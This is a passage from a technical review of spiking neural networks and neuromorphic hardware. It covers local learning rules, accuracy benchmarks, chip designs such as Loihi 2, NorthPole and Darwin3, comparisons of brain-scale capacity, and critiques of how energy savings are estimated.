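The brain probably does not send exact errors backwards through its layers. Many researchers have therefore looked for rules that use only signals available at each synapse. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Spike-based neuromorphic computing*, describe as strengthening a synapse when the sending neuron fires before the receiving one and weakening it otherwise. In a common version, the change shrinks as the gap between the spikes grows:

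change = A · e^(−gap/τ)

With A = 0.01 and τ = 20 milliseconds, a synapse's weight increases by 0.006 if the sender fires 10 milliseconds before the receiver. The rule needs only a fading record of each neuron's recent spikes, so its memory use does not depend on T, and it suits neuromorphic chips well. But it strengthens any recurring pattern, whether or not the pattern helps with the task. Caviglia and colleagues report that networks trained this way work only up to about five layers. Even on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, their accuracy is well below that of networks trained with surrogate gradients.

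Other rules add a signal about success or failure. In e-prop, which Guillaume Bellec, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues published in 2020, the weight change is:

change ∝ eligibility trace × learning signal

The eligibility trace is a fading record, kept at the synapse, of how recent input there affected the receiving neuron. The learning signal measures how that neuron's activity contributes to the error at the output. The product of the two approximates the true gradient but omits the effect of a neuron's spikes on the later spikes of other neurons. Using e-prop, networks with neurons that adapt slowly to their own firing learned a task that required combining cues over hundreds of time steps. Networks of ordinary leaky integrate-and-fire neurons failed at it.

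E-prop's memory use does not grow with the number of time steps, but it can still be large. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million synapses between them, and storing a trace for each synapse takes as much memory as storing the receiving layer's voltages over 1,000 steps. Backpropagation through time would therefore need less memory for short sequences. If the neurons are simple, e-prop can use less memory by having all the synapses from one sending neuron share a trace.

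Some methods combine the two approaches, using backpropagation between layers at each step and traces to link the steps. Their memory use stays constant as T grows, but they must still send errors back through the whole network, which is difficult on a chip built for local communication.

### Accuracy on images and language

Most accuracy comparisons use a standard subset of ImageNet with 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. An early spiking transformer, Spikformer, reached 74.8% accuracy with four time steps, and *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) notes that several newer designs have passed 80%. The table compares some of the best results with those of conventional networks of similar size or, for converted networks, with those of the original network. Its figures come from Yao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, *SAFformer* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues,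 2026) and *A New Perspective on ANN-to-SNN Conversion* (2026).

| Spiking network | Parameters | T | Accuracy | Conventional network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SpikeFormer | 19 million | 4 | 79.8% | DeiT-S, 22 million | 79.8% |
| SAFformer | 27 million | 4 | 80.4% | Swin-T, 29 million | 81.3% |
| MSViT | 30 million | 4 | 83.0% | Swin-T, 29 million | 81.3% |
| E-SpikeFormer | 52 million | 4 | 80.6% | CAFormer-M36, 56 million | 85.2% |
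| E-SpikeFormer | 83 million | 8 | 84.0% | ConvNeXt-B, 89 million | 83.8% |
| ResNet-34, converted | 22 million | 64 | 74.1% | the original | 76.4% |
| ViT-B/16, converted | 86 million | 3 | 82.9% | the original | 82.9% |
| EVA, converted | 1.07 billion | 8 | 89.4% | the original | 89.6% |

The gap depends heavily on which conventional network is the baseline. DeiT-S and Swin-T date from 2021, and E-SpikeFormer is 4.6 points behind the stronger CAFormer. Yao and colleagues also helped their large models by training them first to fill in hidden parts of images and then to imitate another trained network.

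Shen and colleagues used a shared training program without such help, and Spikformer and a small version of QKFormer, a newer design, each scored only about 74%. They acknowledge that the shared program lowered QKFormer's score by a few points.

They also found that Spikformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 82.8% when the network received images as spike rates rather than as ordinary pixel values repeated at each step. Much of the accuracy in these comparisons therefore depends on a first layer that does conventional arithmetic.

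There is less evidence on language. The SST-2 test measures how accurately a model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. *Closing the Theory-Practice Gap in Spiking Transformers via Effective Dimension* (2026) gives accuracies of 87.8% for SpikingBERT at T = 4 and 92.4% for BERT, the conventional model it imitates. SpikingBERT has fewer layers, so spikes may explain only part of the difference. Liu and colleagues used their multi-valued neurons to convert BERT itself with almost no loss of accuracy at T = 4.

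Spiking neurons have memory, so spiking networks might do best on sequences. Shen and colleagues tested three spiking transformers on CIFAR-10 images fed in as a single line of pixels. The networks scored between 82.3% and 85.6%, and a conventional transformer with a similar front end scored 85.6%. But the test made little use of the spiking neurons' memory, because the spiking networks received the whole line at once, repeated over four steps.

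### Processing time steps in parallel

Several recent methods speed up training by not processing the time steps one by one. Yao and colleagues train with spike counts from 0 to 4, whole numbers like SpikingBrain's, and a neuromorphic chip can turn these counts back into spikes. Together with a more efficient network design, this cut the training time of a 10-million-parameter network from 63 hours to 12 on eight A100 GPUs. The spike counts alone raised accuracy from 71.3% to 77.8%, because a neuron could signal how strong its input was.

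The drawback is that the order of those spikes carries no information, and for still images the network trains much like a quantised one. Castagnetti and colleagues make a similar trade-off with spikes that can take several values. Their network processed event-camera recordings in one time step, while earlier networks needed ten or more.

Other methods keep the sequence but change the neuron. In 2023 Wei Fang and colleagues removed the reset, the drop in voltage after a neuron fires, which allows a GPU to calculate a neuron's voltages for all steps in one matrix multiplication. Without the reset, a strong input can keep the neuron firing for longer. In its basic form, this neuron also uses later inputs to calculate earlier outputs, so it can't process a live stream. SpikingSSM, a network for long sequences, keeps the reset but uses a small second network to predict its effect during training.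 On handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, its accuracy is 99.6%, compared with 99.75% for the best conventional network in Shen and colleagues' comparison.

All these methods make spiking networks easier to train on GPUs, the hardware that neuromorphic chips are supposed to improve on. Xie and colleagues trained SAFformer on six RTX 3090 gaming GPUs, and SpikingBrain needed hundreds of data-centre GPUs. Even Caviglia and colleagues' comparison of learning rules on small networks took about 850 GPU hours. Designs that run poorly on GPUs are expensive to test, which may be one reason why the most accurate spiking networks have come to resemble quantised networks.

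### Learning on the chip

Researchers have trained networks on neuromorphic chips, but only small ones. In 2022 Amirhossein Rostami and colleagues used e-prop on a SpiNNaker2 prototype to train a network with 25,000 weights to recognise spoken commands. The network reached 91% accuracy with 680 kilobytes of memory. Alpha Renner and colleagues ran a form of backpropagation entirely on Loihi to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with about 96% accuracy. The largest E-SpikeFormer has 173 million parameters, about 7,000 times as many as Rostami's network.

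Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning new things without losing old ones, suits these chips better, since a robot or sensor can't supply the large batches that GPUs need. In 2020 Nabil Imam and Thomas Cleland reported that Loihi could learn ten smells from one example each and recognise them despite heavy noise. Nik Dennler and colleagues later found that the network generalised poorly to new recordings of the same gas, and that a simple lookup table could match its results on the original task.

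In 2025 Elvin Hajizada and colleagues demonstrated continual learning of new objects on Loihi 2. A conventional network, trained beforehand, turned images into features. Only the last stage, which compares each object with stored examples, learned on the chip.

On this evidence, local rules could not replace large-scale gradient training. They have not worked well in deep networks, and the methods that do work there need errors from the whole network. According to Caviglia and colleagues, no method that avoids gradients entirely, such as evolving the weights, has matched surrogate gradients on ImageNet. The best reason to expect more from local learning is that the brain learns using signals available at or near its 10^14 synapses. But neuroscientists don't know what rule it uses, and evolution may have supplied much of the structure that makes the rule work. For now, on-chip learning is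 more plausible for adapting a small part of a network after GPUs have trained the rest.

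## How neuromorphic chips work and how much they hold

Neuromorphic chips store weights beside the circuits that use them. This avoids most of the memory traffic that slows GPUs but leaves room for far fewer weights. One example is Intel's 2021 research chip Loihi 2, which Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* still presented in July 2026 as the company's current neuromorphic chip.

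### One spike's path through Loihi 2

Loihi 2 is a grid of 32 routers with four cores attached to each, or 128 cores in all. Intel reserves a few of them for special purposes, which left 120 for the language model that Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran on the chip. Each core has its own memory and can hold up to 8,192 neurons. A spike travels as follows:

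1. The core runs a short program for each of its neurons. The program reads the input that has built up for this time step, updates the neuron's state and determines whether the neuron fires.
2. If it fires, a second program sends a message to every core that holds one of its targets. A neuron with 1,000 targets in five cores usually needs five messages, not 1,000.
3. Routers pass each message along the grid, first horizontally and then vertically.
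4. The receiving core reads the weights for that spike from its own memory and adds them to the inputs of the target neurons.
5. Every core waits until the slowest has finished and all messages have arrived. Then the next step begins.

Developers write the neuron program for Loihi 2 themselves, so they can use models other than the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. A message can also carry a whole number, which the receiving core multiplies by each weight. According to *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025), weights have 8 bits, while messages and neuron states can have 24. The chip can therefore run quantised networks as well as spiking ones.

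The length of a step depends on how much work the chip has to do. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) gives a minimum of 200 nanoseconds. A GPU takes more than ten times as long just to start a program.

### Where Loihi 2 slows down

Timcheck and colleagues model the runtime of Loihi 2 by assuming that each step takes at least as long as the slowest of five processes. They measured the speed of each process with a small network that puts little load on the other four.

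| Possible bottleneck | Test network |
|---|---|
| Synchronising the cores | Two cores with one neuron each, sending no messages |
| Updating neurons | One core with 4,095 neurons that never fire |
| Adding up weighted inputs | Every neuron in one core sends to every neuron in another, through one-bit weights |
| Reading weights from memory | The same two cores, with 8-bit weights that are nearly all zero |
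| Carrying messages | Twelve pairs of cores, all sending along the same link |

The model's predictions correlated closely (0.97 or higher) with times measured on the chip, both for network layers of many sizes and for an optimisation program. Steps on the chip take somewhat longer than predicted because computation and communication don't overlap perfectly.

Each step takes as long as the busiest core or link needs to finish. If 119 cores finish in one microsecond and the last takes ten, the step takes ten microseconds. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026), a simulator of large neuromorphic systems, puts fewer neurons on the cores that contain the most active ones. This shortens the step but can require more chips.

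Zero weights don't always save time or memory. If a core stores its weights as a full table, it skips the arithmetic for a zero but still has to read it. A core can store only the non-zero weights, but then it must also store their positions. Abreu and colleagues used weights with only three possible values, and about 35% of the weights were zero. Storing only the non-zero ones would have taken 7.5 times as much memory as the full table.

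Message traffic depends on where developers place the neurons. Suppose 64 cores each send messages to 64 others, and each router serves one sender and one receiver. If the routers in use form a solid square, the busiest link between them carries twice as much traffic as the busiest link in an X-shaped arrangement. But the X needs a grid of 1,024 routers, most of them idle, and a Loihi 2 chip has 32. Scattering neurons over the cores at random needs fewer routers, and it helped on real chips. Timcheck and colleagues' optimisation program ran faster this way than when they filled the chip column by column.

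Links between chips are slower still. Intel's Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, can move 3.5 petabytes a second between cores but only 5 terabytes a second between chips, 700 times less. When Abreu and colleagues spread their language model over 24 chips, it processed prompts at less than half the speed they had estimated from one chip, partly because of these links. The slowdown stopped growing after about five chips, since each chip passed only one list of numbers to the next. A brain-like network with long-range connections between many regions would send more traffic over the slow links.

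### Other digital designs

SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, mainly imitates the brain's way of communicating. Each chip has 152 small ARM processors of a kind common in simple devices. They run without an operating system (Gonzalez, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *SpiNNaker2*). Each processor has 128 kilobytes of memory for one small program and sleeps until a message arrives. When a neuron fires, its processor sends a packet containing the neuron's number, and routers copy the packet wherever the route divides.

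SpiNNaker2 implements its neurons in ordinary software, so it can run almost any neuron model. It also has circuits for the matrix arithmetic of conventional networks. General-purpose processors, however, usually need more time and energy to update a neuron than circuits designed for the purpose.

Each SpiNNaker2 chip also has 2 gigabytes of outside memory. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the project had made more than 35,000 chips, with about 5 million processors in total. Together these chips have 70 terabytes of outside memory, enough for 14 trillion synapses at five bytes each, or about a seventh of the lower estimate for a human brain. However, the chips would have to fetch those synapses from outside memory, which would bring back some of the traffic that neuromorphic chips are designed to avoid.

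IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, is much less flexible. It has about 4,000 cores, each with 256 neurons and 256 inputs, according to the comparison in *Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023). Each core stores its connections in a crossbar, a grid with one position for every possible pairing of an input and a neuron. Looking up a connection is simple, but a missing connection takes up as much room as a real one. TrueNorth cannot learn, and all its neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

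For its later chip, NorthPole, IBM dropped the spikes but kept the memory beside the computing units. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory. The chip runs conventional networks trained elsewhere, with 8-, 4- or 2-bit weights. The weights stay on the chip, and only inputs and outputs move on and off it. Its cores can read their memory at a combined 13 terabytes a second, compared with 7.7 for a B200 GPU, although NorthPole uses an older manufacturing process and its whole card typically draws less than 55 watts.

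Large models need many such cards:

| Language model | Parameters | NorthPole cards |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1 | 3 billion | 16 |
| Granite-3.3 | 8 billion | 84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 104 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 440 |

At four bits per weight, the largest of these models takes up about 60 gigabytes, a third of one B200's memory. The cards also have to store a running record of each user's text, which explains part of the difference. NorthPole shows that a chip can benefit from local memory without using spikes.

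China's Darwin chips, which Zhejiang University developed with Zhejiang Lab, are closer to Loihi 2. Darwin3 has 575 neuron cores that each hold up to 4,096 neurons, or 2.35 million in total. It has instructions designed for spiking networks. Apart from loading and storing data, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs only two of them, one to update its voltage and one to compare that voltage with the threshold and send a spike. Developers can also program learning rules. Ma and colleagues trained a small network on the chip to recognise handwritten digits with 96% accuracy.

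Darwin3 saves memory by compressing regular patterns of connections. If a neuron's targets are numbered consecutively, for example, the chip stores the first number and a count instead of the whole list. This works well for the layers of an image network but would save less on the irregular wiring of a real brain.

*DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids slow links between chips by attaching 64 Darwin3 chips to one 30-centimetre silicon wafer that contains the wiring between them. The wafer uses about 100 watts. A larger machine, called Darwin Monkey or Wukong, has 960 Darwin3 chips in 15 servers and uses about 2,000 watts, according to Zhejiang University.

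### Analogue neurons that run faster than biology

All these chips calculate a neuron's voltage as a number. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, instead has an electrical circuit for each neuron, with a real voltage that rises, leaks away and resets. The circuit changes continuously, so there are no time steps. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) describes a chip with 512 such circuits, which run about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons. Two small digital processors on the chip can measure the voltages and change the weights, so researchers can program their own learning rules.

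This speed makes the chip harder to connect to other devices. One second of a robot's camera images would last almost 17 minutes on the chip's timescale. A delay of one microsecond between two chips corresponds to a millisecond in the brain, about the length of a spike. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) describes the developers' method for linking several chips.

An analogue circuit can't take turns simulating different neurons the way a digital core can, so every neuron needs its own piece of silicon. The analogue BrainScaleS-1 system used a whole 20-centimetre wafer. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) gives its capacity as about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses, or about 215 per neuron. Researchers can join circuits to build neurons with up to 14,000 inputs, more than most neurons in a brain have, but the wafer has only enough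 synapses for about 3,000 neurons of that size.

### Doing arithmetic inside the memory

Even on Loihi 2, a core has to read a weight from memory before it can use it. Analogue in-memory computing removes this step by using the memory devices themselves to do the multiplication. Each device is a resistor whose adjustable conductance (how easily it lets current through) represents a weight. The devices sit where horizontal wires cross vertical ones.

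The chip applies the inputs to the horizontal wires as voltages. By Ohm's law, the current through each device equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents that flow into the same vertical wire add up:

current = V₁G₁ + V₂G₂ + V₃G₃ + …

For example, 0.2 volts across a conductance of 10 microsiemens produces 2 microamperes, and 0.1 volts across 30 microsiemens produces 3 microamperes. A wire that collects both carries 5 microamperes, which is the kind of weighted sum a neuron computes. An array with 256 wires in each direction does 65,536 multiplications at once without moving any weights. Since a conductance can't be negative, designers often use two devices for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

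Phase-change memory is one of the leading types of device. Its material conducts poorly when its atoms are disordered, as in glass, and well when they form a crystal. Short pulses of current heat the material and either switch it between these states or leave it partly crystalline, with a conductance in between.

Two analogue devices that should have the same conductance differ slightly, and a single device gives slightly different readings each time. This noise limits how many values a device can reliably represent, so analogue weights usually have only a few bits of precision.

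Phase-change devices also drift, because the disordered material slowly settles after each write and conducts less and less:

G(t) = G₀ · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Here G₀ is the conductance at time t₀ after writing, and ν describes how fast the device drifts. If ν is 0.05, the conductance falls by 11% each time the elapsed time grows tenfold, and by 43% between one second and one day after writing. Devices drift at different rates, so the chip can't fully correct for this by scaling up all its results by the same factor.

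Another drawback is the need to convert signals. The rest of the chip is normally digital, so the chip has to turn every input into a voltage and every output current back into a number. Suppose a wire adds up 256 products of 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights. The total can be anything from 0 to 57,600, which takes 16 bits to record exactly. An 8-bit converter has only 256 levels, so each level has to represent about 225 different totals. More precise converters take up more space and energy, which can cancel out much of what the array saves.

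Analogue chips still store far fewer parameters than modern AI models have. *Memory Is All You Need* (2024) describes an IBM prototype with 35 million phase-change devices that stores up to 17 million parameters, though it confuses this prototype with the digital NorthPole. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 470 such chips.

### The Peking University chip

In July 2026, researchers from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a phase-change chip in *Science*. It attracted attention because it was up to 478 times faster than NVIDIA's A100 GPU. Peking University made a stronger claim in the headline *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026).

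The chip's task was to reconstruct the shape of the cortex from brain scans. It did not run a brain-like AI, and its speed is not evidence of how fast a brain works. In this kind of program, a neural network calculates how each point on a simple starting surface should move, and the program moves the points in small steps until the surface has the right folds. After each step, it checks the error and adjusts the size of the next step. Doctors could use the resulting 3D models during surgery or to detect disease.

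The chip stores the network's weights as conductances. These conductances drift over time, which is normally one of the technology's main weaknesses, but the team controlled the drift precisely enough to use it for part of the step-by-step calculation. One iteration takes 2.12 milliseconds, according to *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026). The full reconstruction takes less than half a second, according to Chik (2026) in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*.

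The new chip's advantage over the A100, which was six years old by then, ranged from 50 to 478 times, based on a mixture of hardware measurements and simulations. The new chip was 4 to 36 times faster than other chips designed for this type of calculation. The result is good evidence that in-memory computing can speed up a narrow task whose network fits in a small array. It is much weaker evidence about large models, because the arrays on this chip cover only 0.28 square millimetres.

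### How much of a brain fits on Hala Point

Intel built Hala Point in 2024 for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. The number of these machines needed to match a human brain in size depends on whether one counts neurons or synapses.

| What to match | Hala Point systems | Loihi 2 chips | Maximum power |
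|---|---|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons | 75 | 86,000 | 0.2 MW |
| 10^14 synapses | 780 | 900,000 | 2 MW |
| 10^15 synapses | 7,800 | 9 million | 20 MW |

The results differ so much because a full Hala Point has only 111 synapses per neuron, while a human brain has 1,000 to 10,000. Synapses are the better measure for hardware, since they take up most of the memory.

Intel's synapse count for Hala Point overstates how many individually weighted synapses the system can hold. Intel's figures imply about 911,000 synapses for each of its 140,544 cores. Each core has 128 kilobytes of synapse memory, or about a million bits, which is little more than one bit per synapse. If every synapse had its own 8-bit weight, Hala Point could store only about 18 billion of them, and matching the brain's 10^14 would take roughly 5,400 systems. Networks that reuse weights can have more synapses than stored weights,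 but a brain's synapses have individual strengths.

*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) gives the chip's nominal limits as about 1 million neurons and 120 million synapses, but real networks often fall far short of them. When Wang and colleagues put the fruit-fly brain on 12 chips, each chip held about 12,000 neurons and 1.25 million synapses, around 1% of both limits. The network in *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* had about 1,600 neurons but took up 41 cores, which could in theory hold 336,000. Most of those cores were used for a group of up to 300 learning neurons, each with 1,280 inputs.

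Copies of weights use up space too. A core can read only its own memory, so if neurons on many cores share a set of weights, each core needs a copy. Oh and Lee found that one spiking vision transformer needed 16 times as many chips because of such copies. The largest network they modelled had 335 million neurons on 1,406 chips, or about 238,000 per chip.

Speed is much less of a problem. Intel rates Hala Point at 380 trillion synaptic operations a second. At Carlsmith's firing rates, a human brain needs between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion. A single Hala Point might therefore keep up with the brain's spikes, although it can store only about a thousandth of the brain's synapses. One B200 GPU has about ten times as much memory as Hala Point has for synapses, but Hala Point's memory bandwidth is about 2,000 times higher.

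Other large systems have similar gaps between the number of neurons and the number of synapses. The figures for the first SpiNNaker machine come from *Neuromorphic hardware for sustainable AI data centers* (2024) and depend on the neuron model.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Systems to match 86 billion neurons | Systems to match 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, first machine | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 86 | 100 |
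| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | 75 | 780 |
| Darwin Monkey | 2 billion | 100 billion | 50 | 43 | 1,000 |
| DarwinWafer | 150 million | 6.4 billion | 43 | 570 | 16,000 |

Darwin Monkey has the most neurons, but the first SpiNNaker machine, which is much older, can hold ten times as many synapses because it stores them in memory outside the processor chips.

The number of synapses a machine can hold limits the size of the brain model it can run, but press coverage usually compares these machines with animals by neuron count. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* puts Darwin Monkey roughly on a par with a macaque. The model of a macaque's visual cortex that Knight and Nowotny ran on a single GPU has 4.1 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Darwin Monkey's 100 billion synapses would be enough for about four copies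 of that model, or 17 million neurons.

Zhu and colleagues' simulation of a whole mouse brain has the same weakness. It ran on 32 chips with room for about 3.2 billion synapses, while the Fugaku simulation used 26 billion for the mouse's cortex alone. Zhu and colleagues also write that a system on the scale of the human brain would need tens of thousands of chips. That many could hold the neurons, since 86 billion would fit on 37,000 Darwin3 chips. But storing 10^14 synapses would take about a million chips, and the 10^15 they assume would take ten million.

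## When spikes save energy

Developers accept the small memories of neuromorphic chips because they expect large energy savings. Most published figures for these savings come from calculations rather than measurements on a chip. The calculations count a network's additions and multiplications but leave out most of the other work a chip does.

### Counting operations

*The Dormant Spiking Neuron* (2026) sets out the usual version, with a fixed energy cost for each operation:

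conventional network = 4.6 pJ × multiply-and-adds

SNN = 4.6 pJ × multiply-and-adds in the first layer + 0.9 pJ × synaptic operations in later layers

On a 45-nanometre chip, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) and adding them takes 0.9 pJ, for a total of 4.6 pJ. Both figures go back to a 2014 paper by the engineer Mark Horowitz. The first layer of a spiking network still has to multiply because it receives ordinary pixel values, not spikes.

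The number of synaptic operations equals the number of multiply-and-adds in the same conventional network, times T, times the spike rate. Leaving out the first layer, the formula becomes:

saving = 4.6 ÷ (0.9 × T × spike rate)

With four time steps and a spike rate of 10%, the SNN appears to use 12.8 times less energy. The saving is more than tenfold whenever the average neuron fires less than about once for every two images. Even an SNN whose neurons all fired at all five of five time steps would use slightly less energy.

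The result also depends on the energy assumed for each operation. *Brain-Inspired Online Adaptation for Remote Sensing with Spiking Neural Network* (2024) uses 0.1 pJ, the value for integer addition, for the SNN's additions, but 4.6 pJ for the conventional network's floating-point arithmetic. It reports an energy saving of about a hundredfold.

Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues (2026), in *NAVIR*, describe a speech recogniser that also reads lips. They use 3.7 pJ for a multiply-and-add, although that figure covers only the multiplication, and they leave out T. At a spike rate of 27.6% they report a 13-fold saving, but their own equation gives 14.9. They acknowledge that the estimate ignores memory access. When they measured energy on a neuromorphic chip, one model showed a fivefold saving over an ordinary processor and another showed none.

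### What the count leaves out

The biggest omission is memory. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) gives 0.18 pJ for a 16-bit addition on a 45-nanometre chip. Reading a number from a small on-chip memory takes 8 pJ, and reading it from DRAM takes 640 pJ. *SpikeQ* (2026) estimates that memory accounts for 78.6% of the energy used by a spiking version of the image network ResNet-18. Storing the weights in 4 bits cuts the network's total energy by a factor of 6.75.

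The formula also leaves out the energy an SNN uses to read and write its neurons' voltages at every step. *Fractional-order Spiking Neural Network* (2025) notes that there is no widely adopted method for estimating the energy used by the neurons themselves. Existing estimates differ widely. In *SpikeQ*, neuron updates take less than 0.2% of the total energy. In a model by Castagnetti and colleagues, voltages account for about 70% of an SNN's memory energy at T = 4. That SNN uses 28% less memory energy than the conventional network at T = 4, but 21% more at T = 8.

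Spikes also have to travel between cores, and each needs an address. *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (2022) included the energy for memory access and addressing, and some newer papers include part of it. *ShiftLIF* (2026), for example, counts the energy for moving spikes and reading weights, but not for the neurons' voltages. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) still uses the simple formula, with a warning that it excludes data movement.

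Finally, the conventional network in the formula uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which developers rarely use on energy-saving chips. With 8-bit integers, a multiply-and-add takes 0.23 pJ, a quarter of the energy of a single 32-bit floating-point addition. An SNN can use 8-bit weights too, and its additions then take 0.03 pJ. It still uses less energy on arithmetic, but arithmetic is then such a small part of the total that the difference matters little.

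*Efficient and Robust Spiking Neural Networks for sEMG-Based Muscle Fatigue Detection* (2026) shows how much the measured energy saving depends on the network used for comparison. Its SNNs used 1.9 to 5.1 times less energy than a conventional network, and 52 to 202 times less once their weights were quantised. The conventional network kept its 32-bit arithmetic throughout, so most of the larger saving came from quantisation, which would have helped the conventional network as well.

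*Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025) makes a rough correction for memory. It assumes that moving data uses most of the energy, so it estimates that an addition uses two-thirds as much as a multiply-and-add, because it involves two numbers instead of three. The usual formula puts it at about a fifth.

### One convolution, step by step

Ottati and colleagues calculated the energy needed to produce one output of a convolution with 4,608 inputs. In their example, weights, voltages and conventional inputs have 8 bits each, and a spike has one. They used 0.03 pJ for an addition, 0.20 pJ for a multiplication and 2.5 pJ for reading a byte from a small on-chip memory.

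| Energy in nanojoules (nJ) | SNN, one time step | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 11.52 | 11.52 |
| Reading inputs | 1.44 | 11.52 |
| Multiplying and adding | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| Updating the neuron, writing the output | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Total | 13.1 | 24.1 |

The SNN uses 11 nJ less than the conventional network, but only 0.9 nJ of that comes from avoiding multiplication. The other 10.1 nJ comes from reading one-bit spikes instead of 8-bit numbers. Giving the conventional network inputs with fewer bits would therefore remove most of the difference.

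These figures are for a single time step. At T = 2 the SNN uses 26.2 nJ, so it no longer saves energy if the two networks are equally sparse. To save energy at T = 4, its spikes in each step would have to be less than 46% as common as non-zero values in the conventional network.

The memory cost should be 1.25 pJ per byte, not 2.5, because the table of costs gives 10 pJ for reading 64 bits. With the correct figure, the totals fall to 6.62 nJ for one spiking step and 12.58 nJ for the conventional network. The conventional network then uses 1.90 times as much energy as one spiking step, instead of 1.84, so it still uses less than the spiking network at T = 2.

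### Time steps as bits

A neuron's spike count over T steps has only T + 1 possible values, and a unit in a quantised network (QNN) can pass on the same values as whole numbers. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, used this to give each SNN a matching QNN, with the same layers and the same weight precision. The QNN needs this many bits for each value it passes on:

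bits = log₂(T + 1), rounded up

Three time steps correspond to two bits, four to seven steps to three bits, and eight to fifteen steps to four. Yan and colleagues prove that the match is exact for a single neuron with no leak if its input is never negative and stays below the threshold at every step. The neuron's spike count is then its total input divided by the threshold, rounded down, which a QNN can calculate directly. In a real network, small deviations can build up from layer to layer, but the paired networks' accuracies were usually within a percentage point of each other.

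Guobin Shen, Dongcheng Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?*, instead matched T time steps with T bits, based on the amount of work each takes. A chip can process a 4-bit number one bit at a time, in four rounds of additions, much as an SNN runs for four time steps. They proposed measuring the computation a connection requires by its "bit budget", which is T times the bits per weight times the bits per spike. On reprogrammable chips, energy per synaptic operation rose roughly in line with this number.

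Together, the two rules show why counting spikes is inefficient. Four bits can represent 16 values because they stand for 1, 2, 4 and 8, while a count of up to four spikes can represent only five values, zero to four, because every spike counts the same. With the same number of bits, the QNN therefore passes on a much more precise number.

### Break-even spike rates

Yan and colleagues then added up the energy used for arithmetic, reading weights, updating voltages and moving signals between cores. An SNN sends each spike separately with routing information, and they estimate that this takes 3 pJ for each step between neighbouring cores, based on Intel's first Loihi chip. A QNN can send its values as a continuous stream at 0.25 pJ per bit. Either network can use whichever method uses less energy.

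Researchers looked for the spike rate at which a spiking neural network and a quantized neural network (QNN) use the same energy. The QNN had 4,096 inputs per neuron, and 80% of its values were zero.

| T | Bits per weight | Break-even spike rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 29.7% |
| 2 | 8 | 12.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 4 | 5.7% |

The 5.7% limit comes from the version of the paper available in August 2026. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites 6.4%, apparently from an earlier version. The limit is strict. If a fifth of the inputs are active, an SNN with five steps has a spike rate of at least 4%, even if each active neuron fires only once. To stay within 5.7%, active neurons can fire at most 1.4 times on average over the five steps.

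The exact break-even rate depends on the hardware. When Yan and colleagues varied the energy needed to move signals by 50% in either direction, the rate ranged from 3.4% to 10.8%. Varying the energy needed for arithmetic by the same proportion changed the rate by no more than 0.05 percentage points, even though the usual formula includes only arithmetic.

They also trained matched pairs of networks and put the measured spike rates into the model. These are the results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10:

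| T | Spike rate | Non-zero values in the QNN | SNN accuracy | SNN energy ÷ QNN energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5% | 12.2% | 82.1% | 0.987 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 16.5% | 90.7% | 1.026 |
| 5 | 7.1% | 19.9% | 91.8% | 1.406 |
| 6 | 7.7% | 23.0% | 92.9% | 1.824 |
| 7 | 8.2% | 25.5% | 93.1% | 2.243 |
| 8 | 8.5% | 27.4% | 92.9% | 1.966 |

The SNN used less energy than the QNN only at T = 3, where it saved about 1% and its accuracy was 11 points lower than at T = 7. The ratio of SNN to QNN energy falls at T = 8 because the QNN needs a fourth bit. On CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 categories, the SNN used at least 26% more energy than the QNN. A larger SNN, run for ten steps on ImageNet, used 2.2 times as much.

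### Why the methods disagree

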